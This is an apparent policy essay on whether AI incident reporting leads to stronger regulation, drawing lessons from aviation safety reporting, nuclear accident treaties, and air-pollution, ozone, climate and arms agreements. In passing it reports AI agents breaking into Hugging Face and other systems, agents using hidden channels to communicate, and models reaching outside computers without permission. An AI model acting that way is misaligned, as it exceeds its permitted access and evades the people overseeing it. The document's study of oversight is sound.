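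Private sharing worked quickly in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government about the weaknesses before announcing them on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

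On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Officials in two countries therefore had time to examine the problem, and one agency issued advice, before criminals could learn of it from the news.

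This case is a good argument for confidential reporting because immediate publication could have done harm. Cooperation was also easy, since neither company had to admit a failure, the discovery was good publicity for the models' capabilities, and both companies needed secure networks as much as the government did. None of these reasons applies when a developer has to report that its model attacked somebody.

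### Whether a report has led to a stronger rule

The October guidance comes closest to showing that information from incidents shapes official rules. It tells testers to look for hidden channels that agents might use to communicate, and to check what their systems can reach on outside networks. Both had been problems over the summer. Hoefer sees the guidance and the White House demand as the start of a federal reporting system built within days.

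The disclosures probably changed the content and urgency of work that had already begun. Three agencies are unlikely to have written the guidance in the week after the visa story broke, and NIST had held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, before the Hugging Face attack. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). All ten practices are voluntary.

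In California, the attack changed OpenAI's position more clearly than it changed politicians' positions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company, which had opposed the vetoed SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53. A company that already discloses its incidents has an interest in making its rivals do the same, but OpenAI's request still removes one source of opposition.

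Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the attack had proved him right and that SB 1047 would have covered it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, though Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the attack.

So far, no incident report is known to have led to a binding limit on developers. The Senate talks about a power to block unsafe models came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which may have influenced them. No one can check this against a bill's stated reasons because no bill has been published.

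The US government has already stopped the release of an AI model without needing a reporting law. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department cited national security and used its authority over exports.

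## Aviation and nuclear power: reporting before and after accidents

No AI reporting law has existed long enough to show whether reports lead to stricter rules, but aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with reporting. In aviation, confidential assessments of national safety authorities led fairly directly to compulsory audits, and later to published results. Countries with nuclear power have reviewed one another's safety reports since the late 1990s, but they could not agree to tighten their treaty even after the Fukushima accident.

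Both industries already had safety rules and officials to enforce them before they built most of these reporting systems. Their history is therefore a better guide to what reporting adds to existing regulation than to whether reporting can lead to regulation where none exists.

### Investigating crashes

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and the crash kills or seriously injures someone or points to a serious technical defect. The country where the aircraft is registered may send observers and must receive the findings. Annex 13 to the convention sets out the procedure and makes preventing further accidents the sole aim of the investigation, leaving blame and compensation to separate proceedings.

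An airline therefore cannot decide which of its own choices investigators will examine, whereas OpenAI did decide this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But such inquiries usually start after people have died, so learning from near misses required a different system.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the FAA's *ASRS*, they told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning anyone else.

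The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It failed because pilots did not trust the agency, which could punish them. As Eisenbraun recounts in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), many also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to act as an "honest broker". NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, mostly with the FAA's money.

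A report goes through the following steps, which Eisenbraun and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends in a report.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.
3. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem.
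4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and sends back the top strip of the form, with its date stamp, as proof of filing.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

The database often lists airports as "Airport ZZZ", which has become an in-joke among pilots, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

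The FAA cannot use a protected report to punish the person who filed it. It also offers limited immunity when it learns of the violation in some other way. For example, if a controller notices that a pilot has accidentally flown at the wrong altitude, the FAA can record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot files a report within 10 days and has no other recorded violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence.

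The immunity was originally broader, and in 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also thought the FAA already knew about most of the hazards in the reports.

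Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee objected. The subcommittee's chairman found that 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the allowed 45 days. The two sides eventually agreed on a compromise under which a report protected only the person who filed it, instead of everyone involved in the incident, and the FAA could finish its investigation.

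People kept reporting after the immunity was narrowed. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Air traffic also grew, so pilots did not necessarily become more candid. But the figures suggest that a safe harbour for AI developers could exclude serious misconduct and repeat violations and still attract reports.

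### What the reports changed

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many concern small, practical problems. After one alert in 2023, for instance, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. NASA cannot order anyone to make such changes. It also cannot count the accidents that the alerts have prevented, and it cannot say how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

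The reports have also contributed to binding rules. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential conversation and tasks by airline crews during take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. NASA says the reports had considerable influence on this "sterile cockpit" rule. Crashes also contributed, particularly one at Charlotte in 1974, in which the crew had been discussing politics and used cars during the approach. The reports helped to show that distraction was a wider problem, which a few accidents could not have established. The FAA already had the authority to write such a rule, and the reports influenced how the agency used that authority.

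### From secret assessments to public audits

The Chicago Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards. Member states must follow the standards or tell ICAO where their own rules differ, but many did neither. In 1953, members were already complaining that nobody knew how far countries complied (Blumenkron, 2009, *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*). ICAO had no programme for checking compliance until the 1990s.

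| Period | Who took part | Who saw the results |
|---|---|---|
| From 1994 | States that asked for an assessment | Only the assessed state |
| From 1999 | Every member state | The audited state saw the full report and other members saw a summary |
| After a 2004 decision | Every member state | All members saw the full report |
| By 2008 | Every member state | The public saw at least a one-page chart, and the full report if the state agreed |

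ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* counts 67 voluntary assessments, while Blumenkron counts 45. Both describe widespread failures by governments to supervise their airlines and pilots properly. In 1997, ICAO shared the overall results with a conference of national aviation chiefs, which recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's members unanimously agreed to them the following year.

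This is the clearest case in either industry of a weak measure making a stronger one possible. Before the assessments, governments suspected a problem but did not know its size. The confidential findings gave them evidence of failures across many countries, and by then they had also tried a method of inspection.

Countries found it harder to agree on publishing inspection findings than on making inspections mandatory. In 1998, 53 African states asked for "systematic and mandatory" assessments and technical help, but described the findings as confidential. Thirty-seven European states wanted more disclosure, as did the United States, Canada and Mexico. A poor country could benefit from a confidential inspection that came with technical help, but published findings might deter tourists. The usual assumption about AI is the opposite, that companies and governments will accept disclosure before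 they accept inspection.

By July 2004, 36 audited states had made too little progress on plans to fix their deficiencies. France proposed publishing the full audit reports, and ICAO's members agreed to share them with one another. Passenger deaths on scheduled flights worldwide rose from 203 in 2004 to 713 in 2005. ICAO's president told a conference in 2006 that the 2005 accidents were reminders of deficiencies the audits had already found.

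That conference decided to publish results, with a deadline of 23 March 2008 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). According to FlightGlobal, six African states, Panama and Cuba had wanted to keep the results from the public because they feared for their airlines and tourism. By mid-2008 every member had consented to publication, which was now compulsory, but each could choose to release a one-page chart instead of a full report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

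ICAO still could not punish countries, but its members could keep out another country's airlines if they learned of serious failures there. Under the Chicago Convention, a country has to recognise foreign airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States had been assessing foreign aviation authorities on its own since 1992, and the EU began publishing a list of banned airlines in 2006. ICAO's audits were probably easier to accept because a country that disliked them might have faced a less sympathetic inspection by the United States instead.

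### Warning the neighbours after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

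Under the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a government must give notice if three conditions hold:

- The accident involves a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or another listed activity, such as transporting nuclear fuel.
- It has released radioactive material or is likely to.
- The material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect another country's radiological safety.

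The convention does not require notice of a near miss, or of a meltdown that stays inside a sealed building with no prospect of fallout abroad. It also sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant, so officials have to judge that during the emergency.

The convention's list of activities does not include nuclear weapons, although "any nuclear reactor wherever located" is broad enough to include reactors on warships. Under the convention, governments may report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would do so for accidents with weapons.

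Once the duty applies, the government must notify affected countries and the IAEA "forthwith" of what happened, where and when. It must then send technical details, including the likely cause, the weather and measurements of the release. Every party must name a contact point available at all hours. The United States and China have not publicly settled comparable details for their AI incident channel.

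Governments could agree so quickly partly because the convention required little of them. A country had to report an accident that its neighbours' instruments would probably detect anyway, but it did not have to change how it built or ran its reactors. The agreement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, though a few hours' warning could matter a great deal to people living downwind.

### Peer review and a failed amendment

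The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety went further by giving countries general duties on the safety of nuclear power plants, including a duty to have a regulator. It still relied mainly on reporting. Each country writes a national report, and the others read it, send questions and discuss it at review meetings, normally every three years. The convention provides no inspectors or penalties. It took effect in 1996 and had 77 parties by 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015).

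The notification treaty came before the treaty on general safety duties but does not seem to have led to it. Chernobyl gave governments a reason for both, and the end of the Cold War made Western Europeans more worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors. Accident notices could not have supplied the evidence for general safety duties, because a country sends one only after a serious accident.

Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the beginning, but its reports and other countries' questions did not lead to adequate tsunami defences at Fukushima. Three reactors melted down there in March 2011, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

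Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, proposed compulsory peer reviews and inspections of 10% of the world's plants within three years. Member states weakened many of his proposals, mostly under American pressure, diplomats told Energy Daily. In one draft, governments would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported that a later version only strongly encouraged them to host reviews voluntarily. The United States, India, Pakistan and China stressed the primary role of national authorities. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reported that Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were among those disappointed with the outcome.

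Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the convention that would have required countries to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and avoiding long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to use these aims to find and carry out suitable improvements at existing plants. In April 2014 two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

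The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. According to a report carried by Swissinfo, it would have forced operators to spend more on safety, and the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country while Russia exported the most reactors. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents also argued the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, which would have to ratify it.

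The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and, without voting on the amendment, unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). The declaration sets out principles to guide countries "as appropriate". New plants should meet aims similar to those in the Swiss proposal. Operators of existing plants should make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", which leaves them plenty of room to argue about cost. Countries must describe in their national reports how they apply the principles, so the main result of this attempt to go beyond reporting was more detailed reports.

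Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, told Bloomberg in *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved. In ENSI's statement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide. Both views are understandable, since everyone accepted a text containing Switzerland's ideas, but the text was not legally binding.

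Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference, wanted to avoid a split because he thought a "two-speed" system, with some countries bound by the amendment and others not, would be a clear loss. He chose broad participation over stricter rules. The EU had made the opposite choice in 2014, when it wrote a similar safety objective into binding law for its members. Willing countries could therefore have stricter rules without waiting for the United States and Russia, but those rules did not cover American or Russian reactors.

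### Inspectors hired by the industry

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to inspect their own plants. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each site, watch the operators at work and write a confidential report. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown, according to a presentation published by CSIS.

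Much of the pressure comes from other executives. Reliabilityweb, a trade site, reports that INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst at a closed session each year. Participants in the G7's AI reporting framework objected that rankings might penalize honest reporting. INPO avoids part of that problem by sending its own inspectors and keeping the results from the public.

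American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. Utility officials gave INPO some of the credit in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time measures output rather than safety, although badly run plants tend to shut down more often. Government regulation also tightened after the accident, so nobody can say how much INPO achieved by itself.

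Nuclear companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident once the responsible plant's insurance runs out. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, thinks this shared liability explains why the industry moved so fast.

Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member. However, Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups have been reluctant to join. INPO may depend on a shared memory of Three Mile Island that newer companies lack.

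### Accidents or reports

| Attempt at a stricter measure | What came before it | Who pressed for it | Who resisted | What earlier reporting contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory aviation audits, 1999 | Voluntary assessments that found widespread failures | Broad support, including from Europe, North America and Africa | No state in the final decision | A lot: evidence and a tested method |
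| Public aviation results, 2008 | Slow repairs and the crashes of 2005 | France and other European states, with wide support | Six African states, Panama and Cuba | Some: audits had shown which states were not improving |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Chernobyl and the end of the Cold War | Mainly European governments | States that wanted safety left to national authorities | Little |
| Binding aims for reactor design, rejected in 2015 | Fukushima | Switzerland, with EU support | The United States and Russia | Little |
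| INPO inspections, from 1979 | Three Mile Island | American nuclear companies | Some members in the early years | Little: the industry went quickly to inspections |

Accidents did more than reports to put stricter measures on the agenda, but they did not determine which measures governments would accept. The Fukushima accident caused great alarm but did not lead to a treaty amendment. Compulsory aviation audits were introduced mainly because of the findings of earlier voluntary assessments.

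ICAO sent outside assessors who applied the same standards everywhere, so their findings could show that a problem was common. Under the nuclear convention, by contrast, governments report on their own plants. Other countries can ask difficult questions about those reports but have no automatic right to inspect the plants.

Countries also had more leverage in aviation than in nuclear power, because a government can bar a badly supervised airline from its airports but can't shut down a dangerous reactor across the border. Frontier AI is in between. A country can ban domestic sales of a foreign model, but this gives little protection if the model escapes its developer's control or the developer publishes its weights.

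### Accidents that outsiders can see

An airline cannot hide a crashed passenger jet, and the Soviet Union could not stop fallout from Chernobyl from reaching Sweden. Many AI failures leave no evidence that outsiders can see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers hold records that public databases lack, but even developers can be slow to notice incidents, and Anthropic took months to find some of the break-ins its own models had carried out.

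Governments could partly make up for this by requiring reports of specific technical events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that nuclear and aviation authorities list certain malfunctions as reportable even if nobody is hurt. An American reactor operator must report an event that sends emergency cooling water into the reactor, and an aircraft operator must report a failure of the flight controls. An AI equivalent might be any test in which a model reaches an outside computer without permission. Staff could apply that definition without deciding whether the event had "materially increased" a catastrophic risk, a judgment that California's law requires for deceptive models.

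AI incident reports would also need readers who can understand them. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to read aviation reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases have no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators, and Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

### A regulator with something to waive

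The immunity the FAA offers is valuable to pilots because the agency can otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. No American agency licenses frontier developers or their engineers, so a regulator has less to offer in exchange for candid reports. It also cannot protect them from state or private lawsuits.

Existing regulators also acted on the information reported. NASA could describe a distracted crew, but only the FAA could order pilots to stop nonessential conversation. An AI reporting office without a regulator to write rules might collect excellent reports for years with much less effect. In this respect, the analogy counts against treating reporting as a complete first step.

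*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicise them, unless operators, regulators and investigators belong to separate institutions. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has technical staff and no power to punish developers, so it could plausibly play the role for AI that NASA plays in aviation reporting, if it can stay independent of the White House.

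Aviation also relies on reports from individuals. A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, whereas AI laws mostly require the company to report. In the haulage case, an aviation-style system would let the engineer who left the network connection open explain the mistake directly. But removing the engineer's name would conceal their identity less well than removing a pilot's, because aviation has many airlines and thousands of similar aircraft.

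### Whether companies gain from each other's safety

A crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, so airlines have some reason to care about their competitors' safety. Nuclear companies had a stronger reason after Three Mile Island. They also lost little by sharing good practices, because most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

AI developers compete, and one company's explanation of how it controls its agents might help another build better agents. They also share a risk, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to toughen its law, which is consistent with that concern. But a company or government that expects to win the AI race may decide that the shared risk is worth taking.

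The nuclear industry's shared interest came partly from law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on whether nuclear liability rules could be adapted for AI. These rules often make the operator responsible for an accident, cap its liability and require insurance. A legislature could go further and make frontier developers pay part of the damages when another developer's model causes a catastrophe. Each company would then have a financial reason to demand inspections of its rivals. This would burden developers much more than filing incident reports, and they would probably fight it.

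## Treaties that began with reporting: air pollution, ozone, climate and arms

Some treaties that began with reporting later led to limits. European countries that had promised little more than to exchange data on air pollution agreed less than six years later to cut sulphur emissions. Governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances two and a half years after a treaty on ozone research. After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents, but a later attempt to add binding aims for reactor design failed.

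Limits on air pollution and ozone-depleting chemicals came when important governments or companies found they could afford them, or even gain from them. Reporting helped show who was causing the damage and how large the cuts should be. But it did not produce lasting limits on greenhouse gases, and it never led to inspections for biological weapons.

### Acid rain

In the 1960s scientists linked sulphur emissions in continental Europe to acid lakes in Scandinavia. Norway and Sweden wanted their neighbours to cut these emissions, but most refused. In November 1979, 32 governments and the European Community signed a much weaker treaty in Geneva. Under the treaty, reproduced in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), countries "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it "as far as possible". Their more specific duties were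 to exchange information on emissions, policies, technology and damage.

Several negotiators explained this weakness in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a UN anniversary volume. Willem Kakebeeke, of the Dutch delegation, recalled that most Western governments did not believe the Soviet bloc would carry out specific cuts. They also left out any article on future protocols, because some of them did not want the treaty to grow. The limits that followed therefore came from an agreement that several members had not meant as a first step.

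The Soviet Union wanted a high-level European meeting to follow up the 1975 Helsinki conference on security. Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the treaty's working group on strategies, thought both blocs saw the environment as a safe subject to keep discussing while relations worsened elsewhere.

The treaty's most useful part, a shared monitoring programme called EMEP, had already been running since 1977. It measures pollutants and uses weather models to calculate where they come from. During the negotiations, the British delegation questioned whether acid rain crossed borders. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official, recalled that EMEP's first results, in late 1978, put the British "in a corner". He was not a neutral witness, but the treaty did go ahead.

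EMEP's models required figures for how much sulphur came from each square on a map. The Soviet Union refused to supply them because they would have shown where its industry was. Soviet specialists instead offered the national total and their own calculations of how much sulphur crossed stretches of the country's western border. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that figures from the Eastern and Western modelling centres could be compared. The treaty therefore lets a country report either kind of data. A centre in Moscow did the calculations for the whole Eastern bloc until 1991.

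West Germany, which had been one of the main opponents of cuts, changed sides in 1982 after Germans learned that their own forests were being damaged, apparently by air pollution. Dieter Jost, a German official, thought news magazines had alarmed the public more than scientific papers could, although the magazines relied on those papers. Germany also had a technical solution, since new equipment could remove 80–95% of the sulphur dioxide from a coal-fired power station's exhaust.

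The treaty took effect in March 1983. At the first meeting of its members that June, Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. Canada then gathered a "30% club" of willing governments. In July 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol that made the cut binding, according to a list in Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament.

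According to Jost, the 30% figure came from a simple calculation that officials in Munich made over an afternoon and evening in 1984. It suggested that fitting the new equipment to power stations would cut most countries' emissions by about that much. The figure was not based on a study of what lakes or forests could tolerate.

The protocol required some signatories to do little more than they had already planned. The Soviet Union already intended to cut sulphur emissions from its European territory by at least 43%, mainly by burning gas instead of coal and oil. Björkbom suspected that it also hoped to divide NATO, which was arguing over new American missiles in West Germany. Every party complied, some of them through nuclear and gas plants that they had planned long before.

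Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. A few days before the ceremony, a British minister told Parliament that the government aimed to cut emissions by 30% by the end of the 1990s (Hansard 1985), so Britain objected more to the deadline than to the cut. Björkbom attributed Britain's later change of mind to the defeat of the coal miners' union and the deregulation of the energy industry, which made it easier to burn less coal.

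### From a flat cut to ecological targets

A flat percentage cut is easy to negotiate but wasteful. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and the wind carries 10% of A's sulphur and 50% of B's to a region of sensitive lakes. The lakes receive 60 units. If each country cuts its emissions by 30%, they receive 42. If B alone makes the same total cut of 60 units, they receive 30.

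Negotiators can make this calculation only if they agree on how much sulphur each country emits, where the wind carries it and how much the land can absorb. By the early 1990s, EMEP and related research programmes had produced usable estimates of all three. The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994), signed in Oslo, replaced the flat cut with a separate ceiling for each country. Its long-term aim is to reduce sulphur to the "critical load", the level of exposure below which current science predicts no significant harm to sensitive parts of the environment.

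The Oslo protocol also set emission limits for large new power stations and other combustion plants, and created a committee to review whether countries complied. It still made allowances for cost. The negotiators' benchmark was to close at least 60% of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and the critical loads. Countries whose ceilings were too high to meet it only had to "make every effort" to accept lower ones.

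Shared information clearly improved the rule here, because no country could have calculated these targets from its own data. By 2004 sulphur emissions in Europe were 60% below their 1980 level, according to the UN volume. The protocols were not the only cause, since heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed over the same period.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols, but European governments mostly did not, and the two sides could not agree on international controls.

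Negotiators settled for the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). It committed members to research, shared observations, reports on what they were doing, and unspecified "appropriate measures". Unlike the Geneva treaty, it expressly allowed for later protocols.

Two and a half years later, in September 1987, governments adopted UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer.

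Reporting under the Vienna Convention cannot explain this success, because governments adopted the limits a year before the convention legally required any of them to report. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985).

The Vienna Convention may also have helped by setting up a general framework before governments agreed on the science or on the need to act. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that this allowed official talks to begin and produced a stronger agreement sooner than waiting would have done. Only two months after the convention was signed, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, decided to call a conference on a protocol.

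In spring 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the image of a hole alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. By 1987, the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also decided to support international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace that decision in *There's Money in the Air*. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s, but CFCs had become barely profitable after the aerosol ban. Its chemists had found possible substitutes, but these were too expensive to sell while CFCs were available. In 1986 two of its scientists used recent CFC production figures, which the industry collected through its trade association, and found that continued growth would significantly damage the ozone layer. That September the company came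 out in favour of limits.

The producers' commercial interests and the scientific evidence now supported the same policy. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, with less competition. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher prices because the chemicals made up only a small part of their costs. DeSombre notes that American producers also expected strict national rules if there was no international agreement, and preferred rules that bound their foreign competitors too.

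Historians still argue about how much commercial interest and scientific consensus each contributed to the Montreal Protocol. *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998) rejects both the claim that a chemical firm's search for profit produced the treaty and the claim that a consensus among experts did. The two influences are hard to separate because DuPont's scientists needed the production figures to see the danger, but the company also had a commercial reason to act on what they found.

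### How the ozone limits tightened

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Within a year after it took effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Within three years, they also had to list products that contained CFCs, and any member that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of those products from the same countries. A country outside the protocol could avoid these bans by keeping to its limits and reporting data to prove it.

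The protocol also made the limits easy to change. Panels of experts had to review them at least every four years. Members could then tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of all members' total consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that voted against it, and did not need ratification at home.

Members soon used this power to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries, DeSombre reports. Governments also added chemicals by formal amendment and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. By September 1999 the protocol had 170 members. A later amendment extended it to HFCs, which had replaced many of the original chemicals but warm the climate. Scientists estimated that the amendment could avoid up to 0.4°C of warming by 2100, according to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026).

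Progress was slower on methyl bromide, a pesticide that American strawberry and tomato growers wanted to keep using. The United States was still winning exemptions for them years after the general phase-out date. The same members were reporting under the same treaty, but here an influential industry had more to lose and less to gain from switching to alternatives.

### Climate change

The UN climate convention of 1992 followed the Vienna model. All members must report on their emissions and policies. Industrial countries submit detailed annual inventories, which teams of foreign experts review. These countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

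Five and a half years later, the Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries binding targets, which together would have cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Up to this point the history resembles that of ozone. But the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, but its reports showed that it would miss its target by a wide margin, and in 2011 it announced its withdrawal. Japan and Russia declined new targets for the period after 2012.

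Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country has to submit a national target and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. Almost every government joined. Reporting duties became wider and more uniform than under the Kyoto Protocol, but Kyoto's binding limits disappeared. This was a retreat, although the chosen targets may still do some good because voters and investors can compare them with the results.

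The difficulty behind this retreat was that in the 1990s almost every industry depended on coal, oil and gas, which had no cheap substitute, whereas a few companies made CFCs for a limited number of uses. A lack of information does not explain the retreat, because industrial countries' emissions are among the best-documented environmental problems.

### Troops in Europe

In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which had also called for cooperation on air pollution, 35 signatories promised to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The promise was not legally binding, only political, and nobody had a right to check that it was kept. In September 1981, during a crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise nearby and left the number of troops out of its notice.

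In 1986 the same governments agreed much stronger rules in Stockholm. They lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. Any of them could also demand to inspect a suspicious exercise, and the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following summer.

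Limits on weapons followed in 1990. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each, with similar ceilings for artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters. The parties exchanged detailed data, inspected one another's bases and destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

Inspections and then limits followed the notices, but the notices did not settle the two blocs' dispute over troop numbers. The blocs had been negotiating over troop cuts in Vienna since 1973 without success, partly because NATO counted well over 100,000 more Eastern troops than the East admitted to having. The Warsaw Pact published detailed figures only in January 1989, a month after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced large unilateral cuts. New talks opened in March and produced the treaty in 20 months.

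Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army and improve relations with the West. The Stockholm inspections probably made it easier for Western governments to believe him, since the Soviet Union had always resisted letting foreign inspectors in. But he had already come to power in 1985, the year before the Soviet Union accepted the inspections. Russia stopped applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, after relations had soured, and left it in 2023.

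### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, began with a complete ban on developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but included no inspections. Governments added reporting in 1986, in the form of annual declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half of the members have submitted one.

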